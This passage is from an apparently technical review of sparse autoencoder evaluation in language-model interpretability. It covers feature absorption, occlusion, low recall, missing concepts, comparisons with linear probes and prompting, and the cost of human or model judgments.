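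Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a general feature stops firing on cases that have a more specific feature of their own. Take a made-up dictionary with a feature for "starts with L" and another for "lion". Suppose the model represents the word "lion" as the sum of two directions, L for its first letter and n for its meaning. The directions are at right angles and have length 1. The word "lamp" has L but not n, and the example ignores the rest of its meaning. The autoencoder can represent the two words in two ways:

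| Word | Activations | Separate features: letter, lion | Sum of values | After absorption: letter, lion | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | L | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| lion | L + n | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

With separate features, the decoder directions are L and n. After absorption, the lion feature's direction is (L + n)/√2. This still has length 1, so a value of √2, or about 1.41, reconstructs "lion" exactly. Both arrangements reconstruct both words perfectly, but absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for "lion" from 2λ to 1.41λ. Encoder weights of L − n are enough to give the letter feature a value of 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion".

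This works because "lion" always starts with L. If the direction n also occurred without L, the merged feature would add L where it didn't belong, and the reconstruction error would rise. Absorption therefore requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four concepts and four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that a specific concept, present in 5 per cent of inputs, occurred only with a general one, present in 25 per cent. The general concept's feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. Those rates imply that the general feature had 80 per cent recall and perfect precision.

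In Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although a linear probe recognised the word's first letter and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main feature's was, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Setting this feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. Once the probe's direction was taken out of the feature, removing it no longer had much effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a feature that anyone would label "short".

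The researchers measured how often this happens by dividing the number of absorbed words by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They counted a word as absorbed only if all the main features for the letter were at zero and a single other feature, pointing partly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This measure misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features together take its place, so it probably underestimates the rate. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information to another token. Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

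Researchers still use the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026) keeps the original set-up, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts and measures each feature's contribution along the probe's direction.

The first letter of a word is a harmless concept, but hazardous concepts also form hierarchies. A feature for explosives could fail to fire on one well-known explosive because that explosive has its own feature. The splitting test might not reveal this gap, because adding a feature that covers a single word may raise F1 by less than 0.03.

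Using a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when a dictionary has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it mixes part of one into the feature for the other. When they added 64 features to trained autoencoders and continued training, the existing features shifted in a way that suggested they had contained parts of the concepts the new features now represented. Hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but have more hedging because their inner dictionaries are small.

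### Occlusion and over-splitting

In occlusion, an autoencoder learns features for one concept but largely misses another that the same activations represent slightly more weakly. Makelov and colleagues observed this in the task where GPT-2 Small must identify who received the book. At one location, the activations represent both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either one changes the model's answer by a similar amount. The autoencoders consistently learned features for individual recipients but few for individual repeated names, even when the researchers varied the dictionary size and sparsity penalty widely.

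The directions for recipients were slightly longer than those for repeated names, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was the cause. They subtracted part of the recipient's direction from the activations and trained new autoencoders. The more they subtracted, the more features for repeated names appeared. The training loss may explain this. Leaving out a direction of length 1.2 adds 1.44 to the squared error, compared with 1 for a direction of length 1, so a modest difference in length gives the longer direction a considerable advantage. An auditor therefore can't assume that the concepts an autoencoder represents best are the ones that most affect the model's behaviour.

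Makelov and colleagues also found over-splitting, in which a simple concept splits into many features without clear meanings of their own. Whether the recipient's name comes first or second in the sentence is a yes-or-no property, so two features would be enough. The autoencoders often used ten or more, each firing on a small, mostly separate set of sentences with the same word order. Unlike with the features for capital and lower-case L, the sentences in each set had nothing else recognisable in common, so nobody could have predicted which sentences would activate which feature.

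Autoencoders trained from different random starting points, or on different data, produced more similar fragments than chance would explain, so overfitting is unlikely to be the whole cause. In a simplified model with two clusters of random points, the researchers showed that an autoencoder with enough randomly placed features can achieve a lower loss than one with exactly one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data. They caution that over-splitting isn't necessarily a failure, since the most economical description of the activations may not include word order. Their evidence for both effects comes from one task and one small model.

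### Showcased features that rarely fired

The letter and name experiments used concepts that a program can check. In July 2024, Anthropic measured recall for four broader concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. It used features that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear examples. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 128-token snippets from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a feature as firing if it was active anywhere in a snippet.

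The 160,000 snippets contained too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure recall. If a concept appears in one snippet in 100,000, a sample of that size will contain one or two examples on average. An auditor looking for a rare hazard would have the same problem.

For the other three concepts, the showcased features did not fire on most of the relevant snippets, even those that Claude and human checkers considered highly relevant. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage Claude rated 10, about scar tissue that stops nerve fibres from growing back. The tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, rated 9. Since one active token out of 128 would have counted as a detection, the low recall can't be due to the features firing on an unexpected word nearby.

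The showcased features ranked between the top 0.1 and the top 10 per cent of their dictionaries by the number of relevant snippets they fired on. Even the top 0.1 per cent of a 1-million-feature dictionary is 1,000 features. But the features with the highest recall often had less suitable meanings. The highest-recall feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, and the researchers couldn't interpret the one for transit. Only tourist attractions had a good alternative, a feature for the history of such places. It fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 but missed some lower-rated ones.

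Several features may jointly cover a concept. In some of the text where the brain sciences feature did not fire, the researchers found another feature that fired near the word "brain". When they plotted the 50 features that fired on the most relevant snippets, distinct groups of snippets activated different sets of features. They concluded that the recall of one feature is a poor guide to how well a whole autoencoder captures a concept. But they could not account for every clear example even with several interpretable features. Anthropic described these findings as preliminary.

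Labels that are too broad may also explain some of the low recall. The showcased feature for tourist attractions, for instance, may reliably detect something narrower.

### Recall without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu's test in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* doesn't use a label. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten more of the same kind. The score is the share of new passages that activate the feature. This estimates recall for whatever the original passages have in common.

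Of 10,000 features sampled from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 1 million features, 2,061 met the requirements for the test. Most of these scored well. But of the 1,347 whose automatically written labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about one in sixteen) had a recall of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to fire on at least half of the new examples. Of those 82, 23 had a recall of 0.2 or less. The correlation between label scores and recall was only 0.24.

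A feature could also get a low score because the language model wrote unsuitable passages. To check this, the researchers showed people new passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones, without saying which was which. People rated 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine ones. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. Some failures may still come from the way the passages were written. Features failed more often when the important word came near the beginning of a passage, which may explain three of the eight well-labelled features with a recall of zero.

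Average recall fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire. Recall also declined slightly in seven types of smaller autoencoder, including Matryoshka. On Gemma 2 2B, the averages for dictionaries of 4,000 and 65,000 features differed by less than one percentage point.

These figures describe only features that passed two filters. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens, which excluded the rarest features. It also had to fire on at least 90 per cent of its passages after the researchers shortened them to about 20 tokens, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the feature needed more context. The filters together removed 51 per cent of the features at 65,000 and 79 per cent at 1 million. In the set of smaller autoencoders,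 average recall was 0.830 before the second filter and 0.983 after it. The average for all features is therefore uncertain, and the features most relevant to a rare hazard are the least likely to be included.

The test is also lenient about recall. A feature for lower-case L could get a perfect score despite having poor recall for "starts with L", because the language model would be shown only lower-case examples and would write more of them. A letter feature that did not activate on "lion" would lose points only if the language model happened to write that word.

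### Rare features in Top-k autoencoders

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested recall in Top-k autoencoders, which keep k features per input. They found features that fired on a sentence, reworded the sentence without changing its meaning, and checked whether the features still fired.

Researchers often increase the dictionary size and k together. On GPT-2, as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k from 32 to 128, the share of features that survived paraphrasing fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. The researchers then varied the two settings separately. Each figure below averages over all three values of the other setting.

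| k | Recall of rare features | Dictionary size | Recall of rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

Increasing k lowered recall by 14.8 percentage points, while changing the dictionary size shifted it by less than two. This seems to happen because many features have nearly equal values around the cut-off, so a small change in wording can reorder them. One feature ranked 128th, just inside the limit, then dropped to 155th after a paraphrase and switched off. Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94 per cent switched off, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest above it.

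The finding complicates the earlier result on dictionary size but doesn't overturn it, because the Gemma Scope autoencoders give each feature its own threshold, so their features don't compete for a fixed number of places. Tian, Tian and Hu found that allowing more active features raised average recall, while Huang, Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered recall for rare features. Part of the drop may come from the second study's definition of "rare" as firing on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs. A larger k makes features fire more often, so the features in this range at k = 128 differ from those at k = 32. The study's averages also exclude features that fire on less than 0.5 per cent of inputs, which would probably include a feature for an unusual hazard. Some features may track wording, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

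The researchers also tried to fix this by penalising the autoencoder during training when a feature that was active on a sentence fell below its competitors on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, this raised the recall of rare features on new sentences from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Recall rose by only 1.7 points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

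Sometimes no feature or group of features corresponds to a concept. Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps by giving Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five most active features on the last token, had the model label them, and asked a person whether any label specifically described the concept or part of it. Claude could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had features in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

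Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. If N is the number of features that ever fire, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below

1/N

That is roughly once in 1 million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest, where most features were dead. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, more than 80 times as many as the largest had, and more training data. The rule comes from concepts that a single word can express, which the researchers counted by searching for the word. It may not hold for deception, which has no standard wording.

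Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has suggested that most features may be too rare to find. In an essay published with the July 2024 study, he notes that the dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as researchers have found. Olah compares the missing features to dark matter, which astronomers can detect only through its effects. He leaves open whether more efficient methods could find them.

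This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that every place has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a model could instead represent many rare concepts by combining common ones. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Olah also notes that rare features matter less. That is true for understanding a model's typical behaviour, but an auditor may care most about something the model does once in a million conversations.

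More features and more data still won't help if the autoencoder's design is unsuited to the concept. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which regions of activation space a feature can cover. In ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a model represents small, medium and large objects by the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A feature that fires above 1.5 detects medium and large objects, and one that fires below 2.5 detects small and medium ones. No single feature can detect only medium objects, although the model represents them with a distinct value.

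Top-k autoencoders can handle some concepts that a flat boundary can't separate, if the concepts point in different directions. But because they allow the same number of active features on every input, they work best when all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions. Real concepts seem to vary in how many they occupy. Earlier research found that truth may need only one dimension, while the days of the week form a circle in two. Refusal appears to involve several. In tests ranging from artificial data to real model activations, existing autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. A new design that allowed for both curved boundaries and differing numbers of dimensions recovered some of them. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single design will suit every concept, so a search that fails in one type of autoencoder may succeed in another.

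### What a failed search can establish

A failed search supports a narrow conclusion: no unit in this autoencoder, at this layer, matched the concept well on these examples. How much that means depends first on the number of examples. If a unit would fire on a fraction r of a concept's occurrences, the probability that it fires on none of n independent examples is

(1 − r)ⁿ

A unit with a recall of 26 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of never firing on 10 examples of the concept. With 300 examples, a unit with a recall of only 1 per cent has about the same chance of never firing. These figures assume that the examples are representative of the concept.

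Next, the auditor can train a linear probe on the original activations. If the probe performs well on new examples, the information is present and the problem lies in the autoencoder or the search. A second probe, trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction, can help locate the problem. If it does about as well as the first, the features together preserve the information, as they would after splitting or absorption. If it does much worse, the autoencoder has lost the information, as it might with a rare or occluded concept.

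A failed linear probe is weaker evidence that the model lacks the information. The probe also draws a flat boundary, so it would fail to separate medium objects from small and large ones. The concept may also appear at another layer, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn from. The model's behaviour can sometimes show that it has the information, as when Claude listed every London borough. But a wrong answer or a refusal can't show that the information is missing, because a model may fail to use what it represents or may have learned not to reveal it.

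## The case for starting from concepts, and the objections

Someone who only checks labels won't notice the cases a unit misses or the concepts a dictionary lacks. That suggests an argument about how researchers should judge interpretability tools:

1. People who use these tools usually want to know about particular concepts.
2. Rating the inputs on which a unit fires most strongly reveals nothing about the cases it misses.
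3. A set of units can all have accurate labels and still lack the concepts that users want.
4. Only a concept chosen beforehand allows a fair comparison with simpler methods, such as linear probes.

Researchers should therefore choose concepts first, and score a tool by how well it finds and tracks them.

### What users want and what label tests miss

In many practical uses of probes, users do have a concept in mind. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mentions detecting safety-relevant quantities, removing knowledge from a model and catching models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue. But a hospital that asks which details in its records predict a bad outcome can't name the concept in advance. Saying that users "usually" have a concept in mind is a guess about how common each kind of question is, and the argument for starting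 from concepts applies only to people who can name what they are looking for.

The claim about missed cases is nearly true by definition, since a missed case is one where the unit doesn't fire. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" that separated English sentences with the phrase "living room" from those without it almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the area fell to 0.64. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase, and it was less active on translations into other languages than on the English. Someone looking at its strongest firings would have had no reason to add "in English" to the label.

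A search of labels can also miss a good unit. The feature that best identified places in Italy, with an area of 0.989, had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the labels for Italy would not have found it.

The clearest evidence that autoencoders miss concepts comes from artificial data, where researchers know everything an autoencoder should find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created activations of 100 numbers each by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, each with 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as is true of real concepts, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. But the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions,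 nearly all common ones. The Top-k autoencoder recovered 43 per cent.

Recovering 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions is sometimes possible. When all the directions were equally common, the Top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, though the other three still recovered almost none. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that earlier tests on artificial data also showed substantial failures of recovery. Concepts may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the dictionary contains a given concept.

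### Autoencoders against simpler methods

Neither training a linear probe nor prompting a model to detect a concept in a text produces a set of units to label. So to compare these methods with an autoencoder, researchers need a task that all three can be used for.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each question, they trained k-sparse probes, much like those in SAEBench, on 16 or 128 features. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on the original activations, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network. Most of the results come from Gemma 2 9B.

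The researchers imitated a practitioner who chooses a method on validation data and only then sees its test score, because reporting the best test score from a large collection of autoencoder probes would have favoured autoencoders through luck. They ran this procedure once with the standard methods alone and once with the autoencoder probes added, to test whether the extra probes helped. They called the design a "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

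Autoencoder probes didn't help when there was plenty of balanced data. The practitioner would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average test score would have dropped slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which ready-made concepts ought to be most useful. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the training labels. None of this gave autoencoders a meaningful advantage. On eight questions where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language, the ordinary linear probe did better overall.

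Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. When their own autoencoder probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When the probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent, but the standard methods were still limited to the last token. When those methods could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. Choosing the concept beforehand made the comparison possible, but the result depended on how much effort went into the standard methods.

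Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on detection and on steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts at each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept. The test set included difficult negatives, such as a related word used in a different sense. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

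The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

| Method | Detection (area under the ROC curve) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
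| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two autoencoder rows use the same dictionaries, so comparing them is close to a direct test of the two directions of evaluation. The feature labelled with the concept ranked a text with the concept above a text without it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent for the feature found by searching for the concept. Most of the autoencoders' deficit in detection therefore came from trusting the labels. Wu and colleagues partly accept this, saying that the published labels tend to describe individual words and often miss more abstract ideas.

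The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Such a classifier can rely on patterns in how the language model wrote the texts. But the ranking of the methods changed little when Wu and colleagues added enough negatives to make the concept present in about 1 per cent of texts.

A different method scores best in the steering column. The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst at steering. The feature chosen by its label was a poor detector but steered slightly better than the one chosen with training texts. A user therefore has to specify the task as well as the concept before choosing a tool.

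### Whether label scores predict usefulness

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders to test whether those with better label scores are also more useful. If they were, researchers could skip the search for concepts and rely on label scores, which take fewer resources. The study covered three language models, five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each autoencoder a label score and a steering score of the kind used in AxBench.

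They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Across the 4,005 possible pairs of the 90 autoencoders, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the autoencoder with the better label score also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders (τ = 0.54) and disappeared among those with many active features, though each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders.

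Wang and colleagues then selected features by amplifying one at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Steering with the selected features at least doubled the average scores. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.133 to 0.328. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the best.

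Label scores didn't predict the size of the gain (τ = −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes among the best steering features. The calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it measured the percentage improvement over each autoencoder's own starting score. An autoencoder that steered well initially had less room to improve in percentage terms, even if its final score was still higher than the others'.

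The study supports starting from concepts only indirectly. Each autoencoder was tested on steering towards the labels of its own features, so none was tested on a concept supplied by a user. The study does show that a label score is a poor substitute for testing the task itself.

### Concept scores can be fooled too

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether common tests can distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that has learned much less. They trained autoencoders on real language-model activations but kept some of their parts random. The mildest restriction let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

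| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of label test | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probing with the best single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Probing and fact editing, which start from a concept, were no better at detecting the partly random autoencoders than the label test, which starts from a feature. Even when the concept is chosen beforehand, a dictionary can evidently score well because it is so large that some feature will match almost anything.

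Training could nonetheless move each "partly random" feature a long way towards a useful direction. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this experiment's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder weights were also free to change completely.

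The tests differed more under stricter restrictions. Fixing the decoder directions at random reduced the share of variance reconstructed to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, but it hardly changed probing accuracy. At one sparsity level, both the fixed and the fully trained versions scored 0.70 on probing. With the encoder's directions fixed instead, probing accuracy was 0.65, and only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7. Probing was therefore the weakest of the concept-first tests here, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace label scores with it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and recommend these restricted autoencoders as a standard baseline. Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained autoencoder's score for a similar purpose.

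### A contest that a probe cannot lose

Defenders of autoencoders have a good reason to reject the comparison with probes. A linear probe can copy any feature by adopting its encoder weights, so the best possible probe detects a concept at least as well as the best single feature. A probe trained on unlimited labeled examples will therefore always match or outperform that feature.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a related result from a test with a fixed set of concepts, each pairing a word with its grammatical role. Autoencoders that received these concepts during training matched them better than ordinary Top-k autoencoders did. The paper calls this expected, because the Top-k autoencoders were trained without the concepts. On this view, AxBench mainly confirms that methods do better when they are trained on the concepts used to test them.

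The objection is much weaker when examples are scarce. In principle, 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one feature among 131,072, whereas a probe has to fit thousands of weights. If the dictionary contained the right concept, searching it should beat training a probe on a dozen examples. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage and didn't find it. However, their autoencoder probes combined at least 16 features, which removes part of the expected advantage. They also concede that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help only a little.

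Supervised probes also have a weakness, because they learn the labeling errors in their training data. One of the 113 datasets labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a single feature disagreed with many of the labels, often correctly. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On those sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate where the original labels were right. The linear probe had also revealed many of the same labeling errors.

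Whether the comparison is unfair depends on the claim being tested. A user who needs a detector has no reason to withhold labeled examples from the probe. Someone who wants to know whether an autoencoder learned a concept without labeled examples should compare it with another method that used none, such as one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders.

### Who chooses the list

Concept-first scores are averages over a list of concepts, so the choice of list can determine which dictionary scores higher. Suppose dictionary A scores 0.9 on everyday topics and 0.3 on kinds of behaviour, while dictionary B scores 0.6 on both. A wins by 0.84 to 0.60 on a list of nine topics and one behaviour, but loses by 0.42 to 0.60 on a list of two topics and eight behaviours. Someone who picks the list after seeing these scores can make either dictionary win.

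The dispute over AxBench shows how much this matters. AxBench took its concepts from the labels of the autoencoders under test, but those labels were often inaccurate, so this choice didn't necessarily favor the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead took their concepts from the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped features with little effect on the model's output, scored the rest against the tags with a version of F1 that treats every tag as if it appeared on one post in 1,000, and kept only the best-matching pairs.

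At several of the sites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still steered better. Features with their published labels scored about as poorly as before, which supports the view that bad labels had lowered autoencoders' scores.

Yet the method also excludes any concept whose tag matches no feature. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, so the two methods weren't steering towards the same concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some features have accurate labels and real effects, but their results don't show how likely the dictionary is to contain a particular concept that a user is looking for.

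Rocchi and colleagues propose a more modest use for a list of concepts. They treat human-labelled concepts as a partial reference, with all the biases of the people who chose them. A good dictionary should be able to rebuild these concepts by adding together a few of its features. Failing to recover familiar concepts would count against a dictionary, but having features outside the list would not. This works as a minimum standard, but it doesn't settle how to rank two dictionaries that recover different parts of the list. Publishing the list before the test, and the score for each concept afterwards, would at least let readers apply their own weights.

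### Concepts that people lack

The most serious objection is that a model may rely on regularities that nobody has noticed or named, which no list of human concepts can include. A concept-first score gives no credit to a unit that tracks one of these regularities perfectly. And because a search for a familiar concept always returns the nearest unit, a researcher may even mistake a unit that tracks something unfamiliar for a poor detector of the familiar concept.

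Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare studying a model to examining two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. What researchers can discover about a model likewise depends on how they can interact with it, and some of what they find may need new words. Joshi and colleagues support this with work by Schut and colleagues (2023), in which chess grandmasters improved after learning concepts extracted from a chess-playing model.

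Starting from units doesn't automatically solve the problem. Most feature-first tests require a language model to label the unit in existing words. A unit with no good description gets a low score, as did the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues could describe only by its effects. Tests without labels do better. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out task, a judge only has to see that four passages belong together and doesn't need a word for what they share.

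The chess example also suggests a way to combine the two directions. Once people have learned to recognise a new concept, they can mark where it appears in new examples and test its detector's precision and recall as they would any other's. The objection therefore limits what a concept-first score covers, but doesn't make the score wrong about the concepts on the list. However, someone has to find the new concept first, without help from the list.

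### Known and unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to divide the work between the two directions. An earlier version had the blunter title *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Peng and colleagues observe that the concept was an input in the studies where autoencoders did badly, such as AxBench and the 113 probing tasks, and an output in the studies where they did well.

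"Unknown" here means that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will answer the question, though they may recognise it immediately. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

One of their main examples is a method for generating hypotheses about such headlines:

1. Train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines.
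2. Select the features that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model label those features.
4. Mark the headlines for each labelled concept directly, and test whether it predicts clicks.

The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word patterns or asking a language model for ideas, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. In another example, researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet activated a feature for "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with that word. They intervened on the model and confirmed that it was planning the rhyme. A less specific feature, such as one that responded to all animals, wouldn't have revealed the plan.

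The headline study is also a counterexample to the claim that only a concept chosen beforehand allows a fair comparison with simpler methods. The researchers chose an outcome to predict, not a concept, and that was enough to compare an autoencoder with a topic model. The claim holds if it requires only a task fixed beforehand, since choosing a concept is one way to fix a task. But this weaker claim doesn't imply that every tool must be scored from a concept.

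Peng and colleagues answer two objections themselves. The first is that the most important problems involve known concepts, and they reply by citing open questions from medicine, social science and audits of automated decisions. The second is that the division is too sharp. They concede that autoencoders may yet prove useful for known concepts, and cite some encouraging results. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering scores also suggest that autoencoders may be useful for known concepts.

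The alternatives they list for the headline study don't include a partly random autoencoder. That comparison would help test their evidence for discovery, because Korznikov and colleagues found that such autoencoders also produce features with clear labels. The language model that writes the labels, or the original representations of the text, may therefore be partly responsible for the discoveries.

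Another difficulty is recall. Peng and colleagues argue that discovery tolerates unreliable features because step 4 tests each concept on the headlines themselves, without using the feature. If a "surprise" feature misses half of the surprising headlines, marking the headlines directly corrects the count. But this works only for concepts that reach step 4. If the dictionary has no feature for surprise, or one that fires too rarely to predict clicks, the method never produces the hypothesis, and the remaining results don't show that it is missing.

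## What each direction costs in human and machine judgments

Finding out when a unit fires takes only computer time, but finding out whether a text contains a concept takes a judgment, which is one decision by a person or a language model about one concept in one text. The two directions of evaluation need judgments on different texts, and for rare concepts one direction can need thousands of times as many judgments as the other.

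### Why recall costs more than precision

To estimate precision, a researcher draws texts on which the unit fires and has someone judge each one. With n judgments and a true precision of P, the standard error (the typical gap between the estimate and the truth) is

standard error = √(P(1 − P) / n)

For a true precision of 0.9 and 100 judgments, that is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, so the estimate will usually land between 0.84 and 0.96.

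The same formula works for recall, with n as the number of the concept's occurrences, but nobody knows in advance which texts contain the concept. If it appears in a share p of all texts, someone reading texts at random will need about 100/p judgments to find 100 occurrences. That is 100,000 judgments at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and 100 million at 1 in a million. Gao and colleagues called the share of label-matching text on which a unit fires "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 simulations like those Bills and colleagues had run.

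Once someone has marked the 100 occurrences, a computer can reuse them to check every unit in the model without any further judgments. Judgments of precision are harder to reuse, because each unit fires on different texts and has its own label.

### A million units or fifty concepts

Suppose one researcher checks the labels of U units with 100 judgments each, and another finds 100 occurrences of each of C concepts by reading at random. The first needs 100U judgments and the second 100C/p, so the costs are equal when

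U = C/p

For 50 concepts at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the break-even point is 50,000 units.

| Task | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Precision of the labels of 1 million units | 100 million |
| 50 concepts at 1 in 1,000, reading at random | 5 million |
| 50 concepts at 1 in a million, reading at random | 5 billion |
| 50 concepts, confirming 100 occurrences of each that someone has supplied | 5,000 |

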